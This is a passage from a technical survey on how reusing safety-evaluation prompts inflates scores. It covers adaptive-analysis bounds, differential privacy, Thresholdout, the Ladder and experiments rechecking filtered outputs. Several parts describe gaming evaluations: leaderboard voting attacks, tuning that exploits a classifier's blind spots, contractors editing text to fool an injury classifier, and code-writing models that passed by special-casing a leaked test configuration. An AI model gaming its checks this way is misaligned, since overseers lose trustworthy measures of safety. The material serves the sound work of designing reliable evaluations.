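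A tuning loop can do the same. Each edit that a team keeps in the assistant's instructions stays in place while the team tests the next one. After forty rounds, the model's score therefore reflects the luck of every edit the team kept, rather than the luck of a single model, as it would if the team had picked the best of forty separate models.

The union bound requires a list of models drawn up without looking at the data, which an adaptive team does not have. It can still be applied to a list of every model the team might have tried, given every possible sequence of scores. A score on n prompts can take n + 1 values, so there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models by round k, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. The logarithm of that number is about k log n, and putting it into Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of order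 √(k log n / n). For 100 rounds on 1,000 prompts, the margin is 59 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. The voting example shows that the error itself grows with k, not just the bound.

### Upper and lower bounds on reuse

Theorists usually ask the inverse question of how many prompts it takes to answer k questions within a margin of error α. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors.

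| How the analyst chooses questions | How the replies are made | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Plain averages | log k / α² |
| Adaptively | Plain averages | k / α² |
| Adaptively, in r batches | A special procedure that splits the data | r log k / α² |
| Adaptively | Averages plus random noise | √k / α² |
| Adaptively | A noisy procedure with unlimited computing time | √(log N) × log k / α³, where N is the number of possible prompts |

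Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the number of prompts in the first row, multiplies it by 100 in the second, and multiplies it by ten in the fourth. The second row is no better than using fresh prompts for every model. With 1,000 prompts and 100 models, that would give each model ten prompts and a margin of 43 points.

Dwork and colleagues improved the dependence from k to √k by showing that adding a suitable amount of random noise to each reply, which works through differential privacy, protects against adaptive analysts. Their bound on the number of prompts was √k / α^2.5. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) reduced it to √k / α² in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. This is the best possible dependence on α, since even a single question needs about 1/α² prompts. The error on k adaptive questions is then about k^(1/4)/√n instead of √(k/n). The guarantee holds for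 any analyst, provided the prompts are independent draws from the population and the analyst sees only the noisy replies.

The row on batches applies to teams that launch many runs overnight and look at the results together in the morning. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing the number of batches gives a concrete error bound before the analysis begins. But the bound holds only for replies from the special procedure. With plain averages, a small number of batches offers no protection, because the voting example needs only two, one for the random lists and one for the vote.

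No efficient method of replying can do much better than adding noise. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to order n², which matches what noisy replies achieve.

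Both proofs construct an analyst that works out which records are in the sample. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round of about n² questions identifies one record. The tool is a fingerprinting code, invented for marking copies of films or software so that the owner can trace a pirated copy to the buyers who made it. Here the replies correspond to the pirated copy and the records that influenced them to the buyers. The analyst leaves each identified record out of later questions, and after nearly n rounds it knows almost the whole sample. It can then ask a question on which the sample is unrepresentative, such as the function in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) that is 0 on every record in the sample and takes other values elsewhere.

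These results rest on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes this too. The analyst uses encryption to keep the replying method from learning anything about the population from the questions themselves.
- The data have many dimensions relative to the sample size. If there were only 32 kinds of prompt, 1,000 prompts would show the frequency of each kind fairly well, and no question could go far wrong. Free text easily has enough dimensions.
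- The analyst knows the population and lacks only the knowledge of which records are in the sample.

With still more dimensions, on the order of n², Steinke and Ullman's limit holds without the cryptographic assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing power.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that for any method without random noise, some analyst with unlimited computing power can force an error above 10 points within about n log n questions. If the analyst's computing power is limited, a method without true randomness can again answer about n² questions accurately, by stretching a few random bits from the sample into something that looks like noise. Rounding the scores is not a substitute for noise, because Blum and Hardt's attack works as long as the reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one. For 1,000 prompts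 that margin is 3.2 points, and rounding a pass rate to the nearest whole percent changes it by at most half a point.

The n² limit applies to noisy replies. With 1,000 prompts it is about a million questions, far more than a development team is likely to ask, since few teams evaluate more than a few hundred models. A team that reads plain pass rates from a dashboard is in the second row of the table, where trouble can begin after a few dozen questions.

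*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) compared the proven bounds for the noisy methods with the simple approach of using fresh data for each question. Even with the paper's tighter bounds, adding noise did better only when both the data set and the number of rounds were large.

### How closely a development team fits the worst case

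The entrant in the voting example submits random guesses, records every score and combines all of them in the most harmful way. Few teams do this, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Theorists have proposed several explanations, some of which apply to safety tuning better than others.

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people often use a score only to see whether the latest model beats the previous best. Suppose a team starts from a baseline, tries 99 changes, and learns from each test only whether to keep the change. The 99 yes-or-no results then determine its final model, so at most 2^99 final models are possible. With that number, the union bound gives a margin of 19 points, compared with 59 for a team that acts on exact scores.

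New best scores are also rare. If 100 equally good models are tested in random order, the best score improves only about four times after the first test. If the team keeps at most five of the 99 changes, there are about 75 million possible final models, and the margin falls to 10 points, not far above the 6.4 points for 100 models listed in advance. Blum and Hardt built a leaderboard, the Ladder, that limits how many changes a team keeps by announcing a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one announced.

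The same counting works for any limit on what the analyst learns. A follow-up by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), showed that if everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into b bits, the chance of being misled rises by a factor of at most 2^b. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) applies the idea to the finished model. If b bits are enough to describe the model, its score on n test examples is off by at most a constant times √(b/n). Measuring description length by counting parameters makes this bound useless for modern networks, so the paper uses a more compact kind of description, which is fairly short for popular models.

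Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, instead limit the analyst's memory. They describe the analyst by an internal state that each new result updates. For a "progressive" analyst, the influence of old results shrinks by a factor λ in every round. With a suitable method of replying, the error after t rounds is then of order √(K log t / n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ). The error depends on t only through log t, as it does for questions fixed in advance. A "conservative" analyst gives less and less weight to new results, which also limits the error.

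How much forgetting helps depends heavily on λ. If the influence of old results halves every round, K is 1. If it falls by a tenth each round, K is about 22, and after 100 rounds K log t is about 100, which is no better than the ordinary adaptive bound (ignoring constants). It is also doubtful that tuning teams forget in the required sense. People may not remember what happened thirty rounds ago, but the edits they kept are still in the instructions and reflect which way the earlier scores went. One can check the condition for the standard algorithms among Zrnic and Hardt's examples of progressive analysts, but, as Rogers and colleagues observe, the guarantee is hard to use for an analyst whose behaviour nobody can inspect.

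In safety tuning, similarity between models is a more convincing reason to expect less overstatement from reusing the evaluation set. The 96.7% figure assumed that the 100 models fail independently. Real variants of one assistant fail on mostly the same prompts, so a lucky or unlucky choice of prompts moves all their scores together. Picking the best variant can inflate the score only through chance differences between the variants.

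If all the models have the same true pass rate p and each pair gets different verdicts on a share d of prompts, the inflation from picking the best is √(d / (2p(1 − p))) times what it would be for independent models. Two independent models at 95% would disagree on 9.5% of prompts. If the variants disagree on only 2%, the factor is 0.46, and the best of 100 scores about 95.8% instead of 96.7%. The sampling error that the variants share remains in the score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

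Mania and colleagues measured this similarity in 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For a test set of 50,000 images, the plain union bound supports a margin of 1 point for up to about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

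They also prove that, for adaptive analysts, enough similarity between models can reduce the error from √(k/n) to about √(√k/n), roughly what adding noise achieves. This bound requires similarity among all the models the analyst might have tried, including those they would have tried after seeing different scores. The measurements cover only models that people actually built.

One explanation from image recognition, the large number of classes, does not apply to a safety classifier that only accepts or rejects. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test set becomes harder to overfit as the number of classes grows, because a random guess is right less often and its score reveals less. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) determines exactly how the possible bias depends on the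 number of classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, but an accept-or-reject classifier has two, which is the easiest case for overfitting.

A high true pass rate limits how far the measured rate can overstate safety. The voting example starts at 50%, so its sampling gap can be as large as 50 points. A model that truly passes 95% of prompts can have a gap of at most 5 points, because the measured rate cannot exceed 100%. But with a 5-point gap, the evaluation would show no failures for a model that fails on one prompt in twenty.

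A team can overfit the test set without any clever statistics, because it has more information than the analyst in the theory, who sees only averages. Developers can usually see the test prompts and the classifier's verdict on each answer, and they naturally read the failures to decide what to fix. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the team adds an instruction for each one, worded so narrowly that it applies to nothing else. The test score rises to 100% in a single round, but the pass rate on new prompts stays at 95%. A broader instruction, such as telling the pharmacy assistant to check every cold remedy for paracetamol, would raise both. The score on the old prompts is the same in either case, and the bounds on reuse do not apply, since they all assume that the analyst learns about the sample only through the answers to queries.

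## Differential privacy as a remedy, and what it cannot repair

The noisy replies that protect a reused test set get their guarantee from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others defined in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. In a tuning loop, the records are the hidden test prompts, and the danger is that a team fits its model to them. Differential privacy can shrink the sampling gap but not the classifier gap. With a few thousand prompts, it needs so much noise that simpler limits on feedback work better.

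### Why privacy limits overfitting

Let M be a procedure that reads a set of prompts and returns a partly random result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets S and S′ that differ in one prompt and any collection E of possible results,

chance that M(S) is in E ≤ e^ε × (chance that M(S′) is in E) + δ

With ε = 0.1, swapping one prompt can multiply the chance of any result by at most 1.105. The δ term, usually tiny, allows for rare results that exceed this limit.

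An exact pass rate on 1,000 prompts is not private in any useful sense. Swapping one prompt can change it by 0.1 points, and someone who knew the other 999 prompts could detect the change. If the system adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to the pass rate, swapping one prompt barely affects which values it is likely to report.

Each further reply leaks a little more information. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 100 replies with ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of 1. Dwork and colleagues use a tighter rule, in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of replies. For the same 100 replies, this rule gives a total ε of about 0.44 but adds 0.0001 to δ.

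The privacy guarantee also holds whatever the team does with the noisy scores. People can plot them, argue about them and write new instructions for the assistant, and the resulting model is still the output of a private procedure, provided they learned about the hidden prompts only through those scores. The guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about how the team makes decisions.

If a prompt x in the hidden set had been left out, it would be a fresh prompt, and the team's final model would pass it with probability p, the pass rate on fresh prompts. Including x in the set can raise that probability to at most e^ε p + δ. The same bound holds for every prompt in the set, so on average the final model's pass rate on the set is also at most e^ε p + δ. With p = 95%, ε = 0.01 and a negligible δ, the average overstatement is at most about one percentage point.

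### The transfer theorem

That argument limits the average overstatement, but a team has only one test set and wants to know that its own scores are probably right. The transfer theorem of Dwork and colleagues gives this assurance. If replies are private and close to the exact scores on the test set, they are also close to the true pass rates on fresh prompts, however the team chose its models.

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, prove a version with better constants. Suppose the procedure is (ε, δ)-private and all its replies are within α of the exact test-set scores, except with probability β. Then for any positive c and d, all replies are within

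α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the true pass rates, except with probability β/c + δ/d. The α is the price of the noise and e^ε − 1 is the price of the leakage. More noise raises α and lowers ε, so there is a best amount in between.

The proof rests on a thought experiment in which, after the tuning loop ends, the test set is replaced with a new one drawn at random from all the sets that could have led to the same questions and replies, each weighted by its probability. The swap leaves the joint probabilities of test sets and replies unchanged, so the replies must be close to the scores on the new set, as they were to the scores on the original. Because the replies were fixed before the swap, this is possible only if they are close to the average score over all the sets that might have been drawn. Differential privacy keeps any single prompt from affecting the replies much, so the replies give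 little information about which prompts were in the set, and that average is close to the true pass rate.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every reply wastes protection on questions that do no harm. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that uses up its protection only when a model has overfitted. It needs a training set, which the team may study freely, and a holdout set, which the team can reach only through the algorithm. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model, Thresholdout does the following:

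1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold, so that a comparison near the border reveals little about any one record.
3. If the two scores differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it returns the training score. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
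5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the assistant passes 98% of the open prompts. If it passes 97% of the hidden ones, Thresholdout will most likely return 98%. If it passes only 91% of them, Thresholdout will most likely return a number near 91% and deduct one unit from the team's budget. A version for teams that worry only about overstated scores does this only when the open score is higher than the hidden one.

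The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of alarms stays below roughly the square of that size. But the published bound has large constants. For 100 models, ten alarms and an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, it requires about 55 million hidden prompts. Dwork and colleagues note that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their experiment.

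In that experiment, the training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records. Every record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then classified records by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlation. Measured on an ordinary holdout, accuracy averaged over 63% across 100 runs. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 percentage points, the reported accuracy was accurate to within 4 percentage points, and the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout.

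A method that always answered "50%" would have passed this test, so a second experiment gave 20 attributes a weak real signal. An ideal vote of those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, again without overfitting. Both experiments used one simulated analyst on artificial data. A threshold of 4 points is also coarse for a safety team, since it could hide most of the failures of a model that passes 95% of prompts.

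### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, limits feedback without adding noise. Applied to pass rates, it stores the best score reported so far. When a new model is submitted, the Ladder computes its exact score and checks whether it beats that best by more than a set step. If so, it reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the team doesn't learn how far the new model fell short.

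The protection comes from limiting the number of possible histories, as in the earlier count of final models. Scores lie between 0% and 100%, so a leaderboard with a 5-point step can show at most about 20 improvements, however many models the team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k models and n test examples. This bound depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas the error can grow with √k when the leaderboard reports exact scores. However, the Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far.

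The step is awkward to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new model's results with the previous best model's, prompt by prompt, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They call this test primarily heuristic, because the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold once the team has adapted to the data. It also relies on a normal approximation that gets worse when failures are rare, as they are in many safety tests.

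In the voting attack on 4,000 labels, this version kept the error within the range expected from the luckiest random list. New bests are rare, so the attacker collects only a few useful lists. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder hardly changed the ranking. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, but not that it reduces overfitting.

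The guarantee applies to one stream of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a participant holds M accounts, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to M. A laboratory has the same problem if it gives each of ten engineers a separate Ladder on the same hidden prompts and the engineers share their results.

### Confidence intervals that the data can check

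Rogers and colleagues found that the proven bounds for noisy replies are often worse than those from simply using fresh data, so they built a less pessimistic method called Guess and Check. It splits the hidden data in two. Any method, proven or not, can use one part to guess a score and a margin of error. Guess and Check then compares the guess with the score on the other part and releases the guess if the two are close enough. Otherwise, it releases a rounded score from the checking part, and later guesses have to meet a stricter test. As with Thresholdout, wrong guesses use up the protection, and correct guesses use very little of it.

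In simulations, Guess and Check beat using fresh data when there were about 2,000 records or more, and it answered roughly a hundred times as many questions as the best proven bound for Gaussian noise allowed. In one run with 30,000 records and 40,000 questions, only four guesses failed, and the certified margin was almost always within a factor of two of the real error. However, most of those questions were easy. The simulated analyst asked a question designed to overfit only when the question's number was a perfect square, or about 200 times in 40,000.

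The gain was largest for scores near 0% or 100%, which vary less from sample to sample. With true scores of 90%, a check that accounted for this allowed almost a hundred times as many questions as one that did not. This helps safety tests, where pass rates are usually high. But the margins in these simulations were mostly 5 to 10 points, and a sample large enough for a 10-point margin may be too small to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 4% one.

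### One hundred rounds on 1,000 or 10,000 hidden prompts

Suppose a safety team plans 100 tuning rounds, and its models truly pass about 95% of fresh prompts. The margins in the table, calculated from the published bounds, show how far the replies might be from the true pass rates. Each margin holds for all 100 rounds at once, with 95% confidence.

| What the team sees | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Margin with 10,000 prompts |
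|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, with a fresh share of the prompts each round | 64 points | 20 points |
| Exact scores, with the same prompts each round | 59 points | 21 points |
| Scores with the best amount of Gaussian noise | 92 points | 28 points |
| A Ladder that opens at 93% and moves in one-point steps | 13 points | 5 points |
| Guess and Check, if every guess passes | about 10 points | about 3 points |

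The noise row uses Jung and colleagues' formula. The best noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points for 1,000 prompts and 3 points for 10,000. With 1,000 prompts, about 50 of the 92 points allow for the noise in the replies, and most of the rest allow for leakage.

At these sizes, noise gives the weakest guarantee in the table. Its margin grows more slowly with the number of rounds, so its advantage appears only after many rounds. With 10,000 prompts, it becomes better than using fresh prompts at around 300 rounds, when both margins are near 38 points. With noise, a margin of one point over 100 rounds would take about nine million prompts.

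The Ladder does better because it restricts how the reported score can change. If the team fixes the opening score of 93% in advance, the score can rise by at most seven one-point steps before it reaches 100%. That leaves about 26 billion possible histories of 100 rounds. The natural logarithm of that number, which sets the margin, is only 24. The margin applies only to the best score so far.

These are all worst-case figures, and noise does stop the attack it was meant to stop. The voting attack with 100 random lists on 1,000 labels reached 60% when the true figure was 50%. With noise of 11 points on every score, the attacker often misjudges which lists are better than chance, and the combined vote's score falls to about 51.4%.

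The noise can also hide real improvements. Suppose a new version is truly one point better than the old one, and the two get different verdicts on 2% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and exact scores, the better version scores higher about 99% of the time. With the recommended noise, this falls to 53%, and with 10,000 prompts and the smaller noise, it is 59%. Noise of half a point would leave the improvement visible, but the formula would then give no guarantee with either number of prompts.

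The self-adjusting Ladder would report the one-point improvement about 89% of the time with 1,000 prompts and almost always with 10,000. It would also report an improvement about 16% of the time for a version that is no better. For a team of this size, reporting fewer results therefore works better than adding noise to all of them.

### Tests on language models

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Thresholdout, or any other noisy holdout, on a safety evaluation of a language model, but researchers have tested restricted feedback on general benchmarks.

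In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study the Ladder's protection when a benchmark has several scores instead of one. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best at one task, or under some weighting of the tasks, so there are many more records to announce. Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the number of test examples needed still grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, it rises to about √k, as it does for adaptive questions in general.

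They attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attack generates thousands of random rules, each of which assigns every question to one of two real models. It keeps the rules that led to an announcement and combines them by majority vote, much like the attack on labels. One leaderboard announced only new overall records. The other announced the task scores of any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task.

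The richer leaderboard was easier to game. In 95% of trials on average, its final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, compared with 49% for the single-score leaderboard. At the 90th percentile of trials, the gap between reused and held-out scores averaged 8.4 points for the richer leaderboard and 4.1 for the single-score one. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most teams would make by hand, though an automated optimiser could make that many. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this weakness. They also designed a private version of the Ladder for several criteria, but the attacks on language-model benchmarks tested restricted feedback without added noise.

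The result matters to safety teams because they rarely look at only one number. A dashboard that shows separate pass rates for self-harm, weapons, fraud and medical advice reveals much more about the hidden prompts than a single pass rate does. Hiding the breakdown would reveal less, but it would also make it harder for a team to see where its model is dangerous.

Current practice relies on simpler barriers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents improve another agent's instructions. The system freezes a held-out set at the start and releases only the overall pass rate after each round. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper argues that the similarity of these gains is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more passes, which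 is thin evidence. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

Hidden prompts can also leak in ways that adding noise to the test results does not prevent. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested language models that write code for graphics processors, keeping one configuration out of the search and measuring it once at the end. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to that configuration. The written specifications for three tasks had accidentally mentioned it, and some models passed by writing a special branch for it. Those branches disappeared when Gallego removed the mention.

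### Why a private score can still be wrong about safety

The guarantees above apply only to what the team measures, which in a tuning loop is whether the classifier accepts the model's answer to a prompt. The transfer theorem keeps the reported score close to the classifier's pass rate on fresh prompts, but it does not cover whether the answers are actually safe.

For the pharmacy assistant that scored 98%, a perfect privacy method with unlimited prompts would report 95%, the pass rate on new questions. That removes the 3-point sampling gap but leaves the 4-point classifier gap. In the extreme case, a classifier that accepts everything gives a score of 100% on any set of prompts. This score is perfectly private because no prompt affects it, and it exactly matches the pass rate on new prompts, even if every answer the assistant gives is wrong.

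Tuning can widen the classifier gap while a private score stays accurate. Suppose the classifier tends to accept any answer that ends by advising the customer to ask a pharmacist, even if the answer leaves out the warning about paracetamol. If someone adds that closing line to the assistant's instructions, the pass rate rises as much on fresh prompts as on the hidden ones, because the classifier makes the same mistake on both. Thresholdout would correctly detect no overfitting and the Ladder would correctly report a new best score, but customers would be no safer.

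Better labels would fix this. If pharmacists read the answers, the team can measure the share of prompts on which the classifier accepts an answer that a pharmacist calls unsafe. That share is also an average over prompts, so all the methods in this section can protect it from reuse. Differential privacy can let the team reuse a set of human judgments for longer, but someone still has to judge the new answers that each new version of the assistant writes.

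Adding noise helps even less in a regenerate loop, which uses no test set. Someone could still make the accept-or-reject decisions private by randomly reversing some of them. At ε = 3, the standard method reverses about 5% of decisions, so a classifier that misses 5% of unsafe answers would then miss about 9%. Because the loop resamples until an answer passes, the extra misses would reach users. This is an inference from the definition of differential privacy, and no published system is known to work this way.

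### Training the classifier privately

Every tuning round also indirectly reuses the labelled examples that trained the classifier, through the classifier's verdicts. Developers could train the classifier with differential privacy, which would limit how much any single labelled example affects its weights. The papers above do not discuss this for safety classifiers, so what follows is inference from the definition of differential privacy.

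Private training would limit how far the classifier's error rate on fresh examples can exceed its error rate on its training data. By the same swapping argument as before, its average error rate on fresh examples from the same source is at most e^ε times its error rate on the training examples, plus δ. If it misjudges 2% of its training examples, it would misjudge at most 2.2% of fresh ones at ε = 0.1, and at most 5.4% at ε = 1. The limit holds after any number of tuning rounds, because everything the team does with the finished classifier is further processing of one private result. It also applies when an attacker studies the weights and picks out a kind of text on which the classifier looks weak. On average, the share of fresh examples that are unsafe text of that kind and that the classifier accepts would be at most e^ε times the same share in the training data, plus δ.

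Differential privacy leaves the main sources of the classifier gap in place. If the people who labelled the data marked a harmful kind of answer as safe, a privately trained classifier would learn the same mistake. The guarantee also applies only to fresh examples from the same source as the training data, and a tuned assistant's answers differ from the ones people labelled. The guarantee covers less as tuning changes the assistant's style further.

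Private training could even make the classifier worse at recognising rare harms. Suppose three training examples show a new way of disguising dangerous instructions, and the classifier would have had a 10% chance of flagging such a text if it had been trained on three ordinary examples instead. With δ = 0, swapping three examples can multiply that chance by at most e^(3ε). At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.35, so the chance with the three examples included is at most 13.5%. At ε = 1 the factor is 20, which is too large to limit the chance meaningfully, but the guarantee on fresh examples is then much looser too. The same restriction that prevents the classifier from memorising single examples also limits how much it can learn from the few examples that may be available for a new kind of harm.

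## Experiments that checked accepted outputs against a better standard

Finding out whether a classifier's verdicts are right requires rechecking the outputs it accepted against a better standard, such as human review or a more thorough set of tests. Adding noise to scores or hiding prompts cannot show this. Two early safety studies did such a recheck, with language models much weaker than today's. The larger and more recent studies come from code and mathematics, where it is easier to establish which answers are wrong.

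### Story sentences without injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and write a fourth. The rule was deliberately simple. The new sentence could not introduce an injury to any character, and a bruise, a cut or anything worse counted. A small classifier scored each sentence, and the system generated new sentences until one scored below the threshold. After 100 rejections, it gave no output.

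They set the threshold at about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the lowest value at which readers still liked the filtered sentences about as well as unfiltered ones. People then labelled 100,033 new sentences, with two readers for each and a third to settle disagreements, and found injuries in 2,447 of them (2.4%). The table gives the results for four versions of the classifier, each trained on one more kind of trick example than the version above it.

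| Training data | Misses, of 2,447 injuries | False-alarm rate | Estimated failures per 100,000 delivered sentences (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| + trick examples written by hand | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| + automatic paraphrases of these | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| + trick examples written with a tool | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

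Even the highest of these estimates is about 500 times lower than the rate of injuries without a filter.

The last column gives the share of accepted sentences that were misses, weighted to correct for testing only one sentence per prompt. If the classifier accepts one in 50 sentences for a prompt, that prompt has a 2% chance of appearing among the accepted test sentences. The loop, which can draw 100 times, would deliver a sentence for it 87% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues therefore drew 100 more sentences per prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, and weighted its test sentence by one over that rate. An accepted sentence from this example prompt would count 50 times. The weights avoid the audit error described earlier, in which single draws underrepresent hard prompts.

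Without the weights, the same counts give between 2.7 and 4.2 failures per 100,000, so the correction changed little. But two or three misses are too few to show that hard prompts were no worse than easy ones. The weights of all the accepted sentences add up to roughly 100,000, so one more miss on a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate would add about 100 failures per 100,000, at least 20 times any of the estimates. Ziegler and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the true intervals are probably wider.

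Hard prompts accounted for many of the loop's draws. The classifiers rejected about 25% of single sentences but 50% to 60% of the sentences drawn in the loop, presumably because the loop keeps drawing for prompts whose sentences fail.

The labels also limit the precision of the estimate. The two readers disagreed on 391 sentences. If both missed an injury in one of every 30,000 accepted sentences, the true failure rate would be about twice the estimate.

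Filtering was easier here than it is for most guard models, because the team trained the filter on sentences from the same generator it would later check and tested it on the same kind of story. A strict threshold also did little harm to quality, since almost any story can continue without an injury. When readers compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered one just over 49% of the time, although the filter rejected a quarter of harmless sentences. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the reliability to this strictness and leave open whether it would work for other kinds of writing. It might work less well for questions about drug interactions, for example, which have far fewer good answers than a story has good continuations.

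The test also didn't include anyone trying to fool the classifier. When contractors tried, by editing passages until the classifier accepted an injury, they took 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a tool that suggested word changes. Training on all the trick examples raised these times to 44 and 26 minutes but made no clear difference to the failure rate on ordinary stories. The contractors could edit both the prompt and the model's sentence. Users of a real loop can't edit the model's sentence, so attacking the loop would probably take longer.

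### Filtering with one toxicity classifier and scoring with another

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran a regenerate loop in which their model generated up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, the system returned the lowest-scoring one. They evaluated the results with a separate classifier, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, to avoid filtering and evaluating with the same one.

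With four tries, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 on that measure fell from 87% to 31% for prompts that were themselves toxic, and from 44% to 5% for other prompts. When the team also kept only the least toxic 22% of documents in the model's training data, the chances were 8% and 1%.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 outputs per setting. The raters also found the filtered outputs less toxic, and their average ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores. But the human ratings and automatic scores agreed less well on individual texts. The table gives the rank correlation between human ratings and each classifier's scores, where 1 means both rank the texts in the same order and 0 means no relation.

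| Setting | Perspective API | The classifier used as output filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Filtered outputs | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Filtered training data | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Both kinds of filtering | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both, plus steering away from toxic wording | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The first four rows suggest that more filtering makes a score less meaningful, but this may not hold generally, because adding a third method in the last row brought the correlation back to 0.49. In that setting only three of the sampled texts had a Perspective score of 0.75 or more, so the types of text being compared had changed too. With 300 texts per setting, the fall from 0.49 to 0.35 is only about two standard errors, though the fall to 0.17 is much larger than chance would explain. Filtering outputs hardly changed the correlation between the raters and the filter's own classifier.

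The errors at the top of the scale also overstated toxicity, whereas a safety team would worry more about understating it. After strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75 were false alarms. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't change, because filtering makes toxic texts rarer. Suppose a scorer flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of texts are toxic, 18% of its flags are false alarms. If filtering cuts the toxic share to 0.2%, 93% of its flags are false alarms.

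Some of these false alarms came from the scorer's known bias against texts that mention minority groups. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4% of those from the unfiltered model and 30% of those from the model with the most heavily filtered training data. The scorer also rated the latter model's outputs as more toxic when the prompts were in African-American English than in White-aligned English, while human raters found similar levels in both.

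Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Agreement between the raters was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They had no agreed way to treat cases such as sarcasm or neutral reports of war and crime. Toxicity is harder to label than injuries in a story, so the study is better evidence of the direction of change than of the exact share of toxic outputs that passed the filter.

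### Programs that pass weak tests

Code allows a cleaner comparison, because a longer set of tests can check a program that has passed a short one. Stroebl and colleagues used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few tests that originally came with each task as the checker in the loop, and much more extensive tests, added later by other researchers, to judge whether a program was actually correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

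If a system resamples until a program passes the original tests, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. That ceiling was lower for weaker models. For several of them it was below the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single try, so they could not match it even with unlimited retries. Much of the problem came from some tasks having poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

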